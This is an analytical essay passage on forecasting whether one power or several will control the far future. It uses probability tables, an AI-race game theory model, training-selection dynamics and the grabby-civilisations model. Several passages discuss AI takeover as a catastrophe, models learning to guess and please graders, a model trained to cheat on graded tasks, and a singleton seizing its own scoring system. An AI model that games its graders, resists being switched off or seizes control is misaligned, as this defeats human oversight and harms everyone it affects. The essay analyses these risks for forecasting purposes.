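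One essayist, who expects superintelligence to force a choice between one dominant power and several within decades, gives a more detailed estimate. He starts from a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to establish a single dominant power and a one-third chance that it will try to preserve several. He thinks an attempt at dominance has a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, because it encourages haste and secrecy, and an attempt to preserve several powers has a three-in-four chance.

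| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | 2/3 × 1/4 | 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 × 3/4 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 | 58% |

The table's catastrophes include AIs taking over the world. A takeover by a single AI would create a singleton, however terrible for humans, so the table may favour several powers over one less than it seems to. Counting half of the catastrophes as singletons would raise the chance of one power to 46%, and counting all of them would raise it to 75%. The chance passes 50% if at least 57% of the catastrophes end with one AI in charge. The essay gives no figure for that share, and some catastrophes might leave several AIs in competition, or nobody at all.

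Some of his multipolar futures might also be singletons. In one, the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence designed to satisfy all their governments, and its choices shape the rest of history. He calls this multipolar because several governments share the benefits, but Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends on whether there is one agency at the top, and here there clearly is.

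These numbers are one person's judgement, and multiplying them together doesn't make them more reliable. They also measure something different from Sytsma's percentages, which concern gaps in income, and from the probability of world government that Assadi's lower bound requires, so averaging all these figures would be meaningless. The safest conclusion is that nobody has good grounds for putting the chance of a singleton close to 0% or 100%. That chance depends heavily on each of intelligence explosions, copying and nuclear deterrence, and informed people disagree about all three.

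The probability of one decisive power should be estimated separately for different periods. The close race in 2026 is a reason to expect several powers when the first superintelligence appears. It is a much weaker reason to expect several a few years later, because a small lead could have grown by then, and it is barely relevant to the next million years.

### Would several powers last?

A multipolar world lasts only as long as its powers don't unite, whether by conquest or agreement. If the chance of that is 1% per century, the world has a 37% chance of staying multipolar for 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of staying so for 100,000. If a singleton, once formed, never breaks up, then any constant risk of unification makes one almost certain eventually. This supports Bostrom's view of the distant future, but it isn't evidence about the next hundred years.

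The risk that the powers unite need not stay constant. If it is 10% in the first century and halves every century, the powers have about an 81% chance of never uniting. The risk could fall like this if defence became much easier than attack, if each power locked in its own goals, or if colonies moved too far apart to conquer. A singleton might also break up. If several powers have a 1% chance per century of uniting, and a singleton has the same chance of breaking up, the world will spend about half its time in each condition.

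A treaty might protect several powers from a race that only one of them could win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to study when it would be in the interest of each of two states to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both states.

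In a simplified version, two equally capable states each value winning safely at 1, losing at 0 and a loss of control at −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the agreement and races alone, it is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of losing control, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Breaking the agreement is better only if C is less than about 2.3. States can therefore trust each other to keep the agreement if both think a loss of control would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good.

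But if one state is already racing, the other faces the 15% risk whatever it does. It would also lose the race by pausing, so it races too. The same two states can settle into either pausing or racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. They find that when losing control seems less harmful, both states race because each fears the other will win, and that this is most likely when they are nearly level.

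Their result makes a close race less reassuring. When the sides are nearly equal, nobody can yet dominate, but each side has the strongest reason to cut corners to get ahead. A state with a large lead has more room to pause, though its rival may then see a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and experts' warnings as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, which should make a pause easier to agree on. They say less about whether either side could check that the other had stopped. Their pause would also only delay superintelligence, without determining how many powers there will be afterwards.

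A permanent agreement would need permanent enforcement, and the enforcer might become a singleton, meaning one agency at the highest level. Suppose the United States and China jointly built an AI to enforce their treaty, gave it enough power to stop either from breaking it, and made sure neither could switch it off. If the AI also had final authority over territory and resources, it would be a singleton created without conquest. Its decisions might be much easier to forecast than a conqueror's, because both governments would have insisted on reading its instructions before turning it on.

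## Can forecasts be made across many possible or actual singletons?

Informed people disagree about whether one power or several will control the future, so a forecaster has to allow for both. The usual method is to forecast each case separately and weight each forecast by the probability of its case.

Suppose the question is what share of the resources within reach will be in use at some distant date. If several powers are competing, the forecaster expects a share of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under a singleton, which may have no use for most of the resources, the forecaster expects 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A singleton has a probability of 0.3. All these numbers are invented. The combined mean is

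0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The spread comes from the law of total variance, which adds the average variance within the cases to the variance between their means:

within the cases = 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.4² ≈ 0.050

between the cases = 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.034

combined spread = √(0.050 + 0.034) ≈ 0.29

About 58% of the total variance comes from uncertainty about what a singleton would do, 40% from uncertainty about whether there will be one, and only 2% from uncertainty about the competing powers. Yet the forecast for those powers still has a large effect on the mean. If better research on competition lowered that forecast from 0.9 to 0.6, the combined mean would fall from 0.78 to 0.57. Halving the singleton's spread would reduce the combined spread to 0.22, while making the forecast for the competing powers perfectly precise would hardly reduce it.

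| Probability of a singleton | Combined mean | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Even a 10% chance of a singleton more than triples the spread, so a forecaster who thinks a singleton unlikely still can't ignore it.

A standard deviation of 0.4 is very large for a share, which can't go below 0 or above 1. It could arise if half of all possible singletons used 10% of the resources and the other half used 90%. The combined forecast would then give an 85% chance that use will be around 90% and a 15% chance that it will be around 10%. Hardly any of these futures are close to the mean of 0.78, so a planner would learn more from the two possibilities than from the mean and the spread.

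### Which singleton is likely to appear?

The range of possible outcomes under a singleton is wide because many singletons with different goals are possible. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) associated the idea with global efficiency, and noted that Hanson's race to colonise space could not happen under a singleton because it would be globally wasteful. But he added that the singleton hypothesis does not specify what a singleton would be efficient for.

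A forecaster can treat the unknown singleton as one draw from a population of possible ones. Only one of them will exist, so their differences can't average out. But some are more likely than others, because selection can act on rival companies, rival models and the traits within each model before anyone has control.

Seizing power is one filter on which AI systems become singletons. Suppose that half of the AI systems able to take over want to use the stars and half would leave them alone, and that the ambitious ones are three times as likely to try to take over and succeed. Three quarters of the resulting singletons will then be ambitious. If ambitious singletons use 90% of the resources and the others use 10%, expected use under a singleton rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the overall chance of low use falls from 15% to 7.5%. A singleton formed by treaty doesn't pass through this filter, and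 its founders might deliberately choose an unambitious one.

Customers also filter which agents survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage, meaning all the copies of an agent, whose members choose between two objectives without knowing which one people will reward. Every copy faces the same conditions at the same time, so having many copies doesn't protect the lineage if they all choose wrongly. Suppose that in 80% of generations people keep only the copies that finished a task regardless of restrictions, and in the other 20% only those that obeyed a restriction. A lineage that always finishes the task has an 11% chance of surviving ten generations. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run finishes the task 80% of the time and obeys the restriction 20%. A forecaster could predict that mixture without knowing any copy's goals, but that prediction would be a poor guide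 to an agent that customers can no longer discard.

### What spreads during training

Selection also operates inside a single training run. Biologists use the Price equation to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, where training repeats each answer in proportion to its reward, the equation is

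change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to programming problems include a guess about how the grader works. These answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. The covariance between including a guess and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.027, and dividing this by 0.53 gives about 0.05. The share of answers with such a guess therefore rises from 10% to 15% in one round. After ten rounds it is 92%. If no answer had initially included a guess, the covariance would have been zero and selection could not have increased the share.

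A trait can spread even if the reward has nothing to do with it. If the answers in which the model guesses about the grader also happen to sound more confident, the model will start to sound more confident too. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. When they trained language models with a standard reinforcement learning method, their version of the equation closely tracked how the traits changed.

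In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations published a framework from Apollo Research on how traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If developers run 1,000 rounds of training on one task, a trick that works only on that task and the general habit of working out what the grader rewards both get 1,000 rounds of reinforcement. If they divide the rounds equally among 100 tasks, each local trick gets only ten, while the general habit can still benefit from all 1,000.

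There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. Each version was taught that its grader preferred one harmless coding style and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. The paper limits its claims to the narrow range of coding tasks it tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find the effect. This small replication suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how its developers trained it, but it doesn't overturn the original result.

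### From reward-seeking to a goal for the universe

Even a correct prediction that training will produce reward-seekers would fall far short of a forecast of what a superintelligence will want, partly because training selects on behaviour and different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that wants high scores and a model that wants its developers to keep using it might do identical work during training, then act very differently once nobody could switch them off. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour equally, and describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

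If several motives are equally successful, which one wins depends on where training started. A model of AI behaviour from Redwood Research therefore includes both how strongly selection favours a pattern of thought and how likely that pattern was before selection. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which small differences at the start can grow. A forecaster would need to know these starting points as well as the rewards. Even then, the motives in such models may have little to do with long-term plans, since Redwood counts wanting to close every opening bracket in code as a motivation.

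It's also unclear how far motives learned in training carry over to other situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two studies whose results seem to conflict. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It readily cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could make it do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader clearly in view.

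A singleton has no grader above it. If motives apply only to graded tasks, a habit of pleasing graders may give us no basis for predicting what the singleton would do with a galaxy. But if the singleton still wants a high score, it might take over its own scoring system and devote all its other resources to protecting that system. The experiments tested models with nothing like that power, so they don't show which is more likely.

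Developers can also change what training selects for. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits, in realistic scenarios, improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. If developers respond to a forecast of reward-seeking by changing the training, they may prevent the reward-seeking, so forecasters also have to predict how developers will respond.

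So selection can justify some adjustment to the population of possible singletons, such as giving more weight to goals that help a system win power or score well, but not yet reducing the spread from 0.4 to anywhere near 0.05.

### Expanding civilisations as a population

There may also be more than one actual singleton, since Bostrom allows for several that are out of each other's reach. A forecaster could then treat them as a population and predict its totals.

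*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) makes a forecast of this kind for "grabby" civilisations. In the model, these civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another one displaces them. None can begin inside another's territory. The model represents each as a growing sphere, regardless of whether a singleton or a million rival colonies fill it.

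The model has only three parameters. One is a power, n, which describes how the chance of advanced life appearing rises with time. It assumes that life had to pass through n hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Similarly, cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell, yet about 40% of people develop it because they have so many cells.

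Earth's history gives a rough idea of how many hard steps there were. On a planet that happens to complete them all, each step takes the same time on average, and so does the period left over at the end. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years, and about 1.1 billion remain, so the number of steps is

5.4 / 1.1 − 1 ≈ 3.9

Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and the same calculation with that figure gives an n of 12.5. Hanson and colleagues consider values of n from 3 to 12 plausible and use 6 as a middle estimate, after accounting for their model covering large volumes of space instead of single planets.

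The second parameter is the rate at which grabby civilisations begin. Humanity might become one within about ten million years, which is very soon on this timescale, so Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a sample from the dates on which such civilisations begin. For a power of 3 or more, this determines the rate to within roughly a factor of two.

The third is the speed of expansion. In the model, grabby civilisations already fill a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one begins. If they expanded slowly, we should see some of them as large patches in the sky. If they expand faster than roughly three quarters of the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, and they will probably have prevented observers from evolving anywhere close enough to see them. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand very fast.

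With these estimates, the model predicts that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control about 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. It may also explain why humans appeared so early. Some small stars last for trillions of years, and the power law implies that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no suitable planet lasts longer than 50 billion years. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any advanced life that evolves in unclaimed space has to appear before then.

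Averaging becomes useful again at this scale. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies that we could in principle reach. If such a region contained civilisations of the predicted size, it would hold about 700 to 200,000 of them. Suppose the share of its energy that each uses is uncertain by 0.4, as in the singleton example. If the civilisations were independent and equal in size, the combined share for 700 of them would be uncertain by only about 0.015.

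Distance prevents civilisations from copying each other, but a forecaster who misunderstands what advanced minds tend to want will still make the same error about all of them. A correlation of just 0.1 between those errors would keep the uncertainty above 0.12.

### How much can one date tell us?

The model's broad conclusions rest on very little evidence, and its assumption that humanity's date is typical is the easiest to question. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some treat us as randomly chosen from all observers, while others think our existence favours theories that predict many observers like us. The two rules can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence.

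The puzzle of why humans appeared so early also disappears if long-lived small stars have few habitable planets, perhaps because of flares or the loss of atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's, and that life on ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems. Their reply is reasonable, but nobody knows whether an ocean world can produce a civilisation that builds spacecraft.

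A different objection is that expanding civilisations may not be easy to see. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may extinguish species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species may keep quiet because they fear this. Selection could therefore favour hiding, whereas in Hanson's model civilisations openly transform whatever they take. If the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, the empty-looking sky no longer implies fast expansion. Hanson and colleagues consider this possibility and predict that astronomers would then find many long circular arcs in the sky, marking the edges of controlled volumes, a prediction astronomers can test.

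The assumption of a common speed is harder to defend if many of the civilisations are singletons, because a singleton doesn't need to race. The model excludes by definition any civilisation that slows down, stops or retreats, so it can't be used to estimate how many do.

### Why the group forecast doesn't cover our own civilisation

The model assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby but doesn't estimate that chance. Hanson and colleagues write that our descendants may never expand, and that this might even be desirable. They argue that today's date would still be useful evidence. In the same way, someone on a strange planet who judges that they could jump 1.3 metres, instead of the usual half metre, learns something about its gravity even if they never jump.

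Let p be the chance that a civilisation like ours becomes grabby. If p is one half, there are about two civilisations at our stage for every one that expands, and if p is one in 10,000, there are about 10,000. The same pattern of growing spheres fits both values, because the quiet civilisations don't appear in it. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, p would have to be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other had ever been active in our galaxy, and below about one in 10 million for us to expect one to be active there now. Hanson and colleagues point out that such a low chance would be bad news for our future.

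A life insurer can tell a 40-year-old customer what share of people her age will die this year, though not whether she will be one of them. The grabby model doesn't give a civilisation's inhabitants the equivalent figure, p. Even if someone discovered p, it would be an average over civilisations with very different rulers. Inhabitants who had read their own singleton's instructions would usually learn far more from those than from p.

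In the model, a singleton from Earth would reach at most about 30 million galaxies before meeting its neighbours, not the 20 billion that light could reach. Having neighbours also gives it a small reason to hurry. If both sides expand at the same speed and would otherwise meet in 200 million years, a singleton that waited a thousand years would lose less than a hundred-thousandth of its eventual territory. That is roughly 40 times the loss from the expansion of space alone, but a singleton with any good reason to wait could easily accept it.
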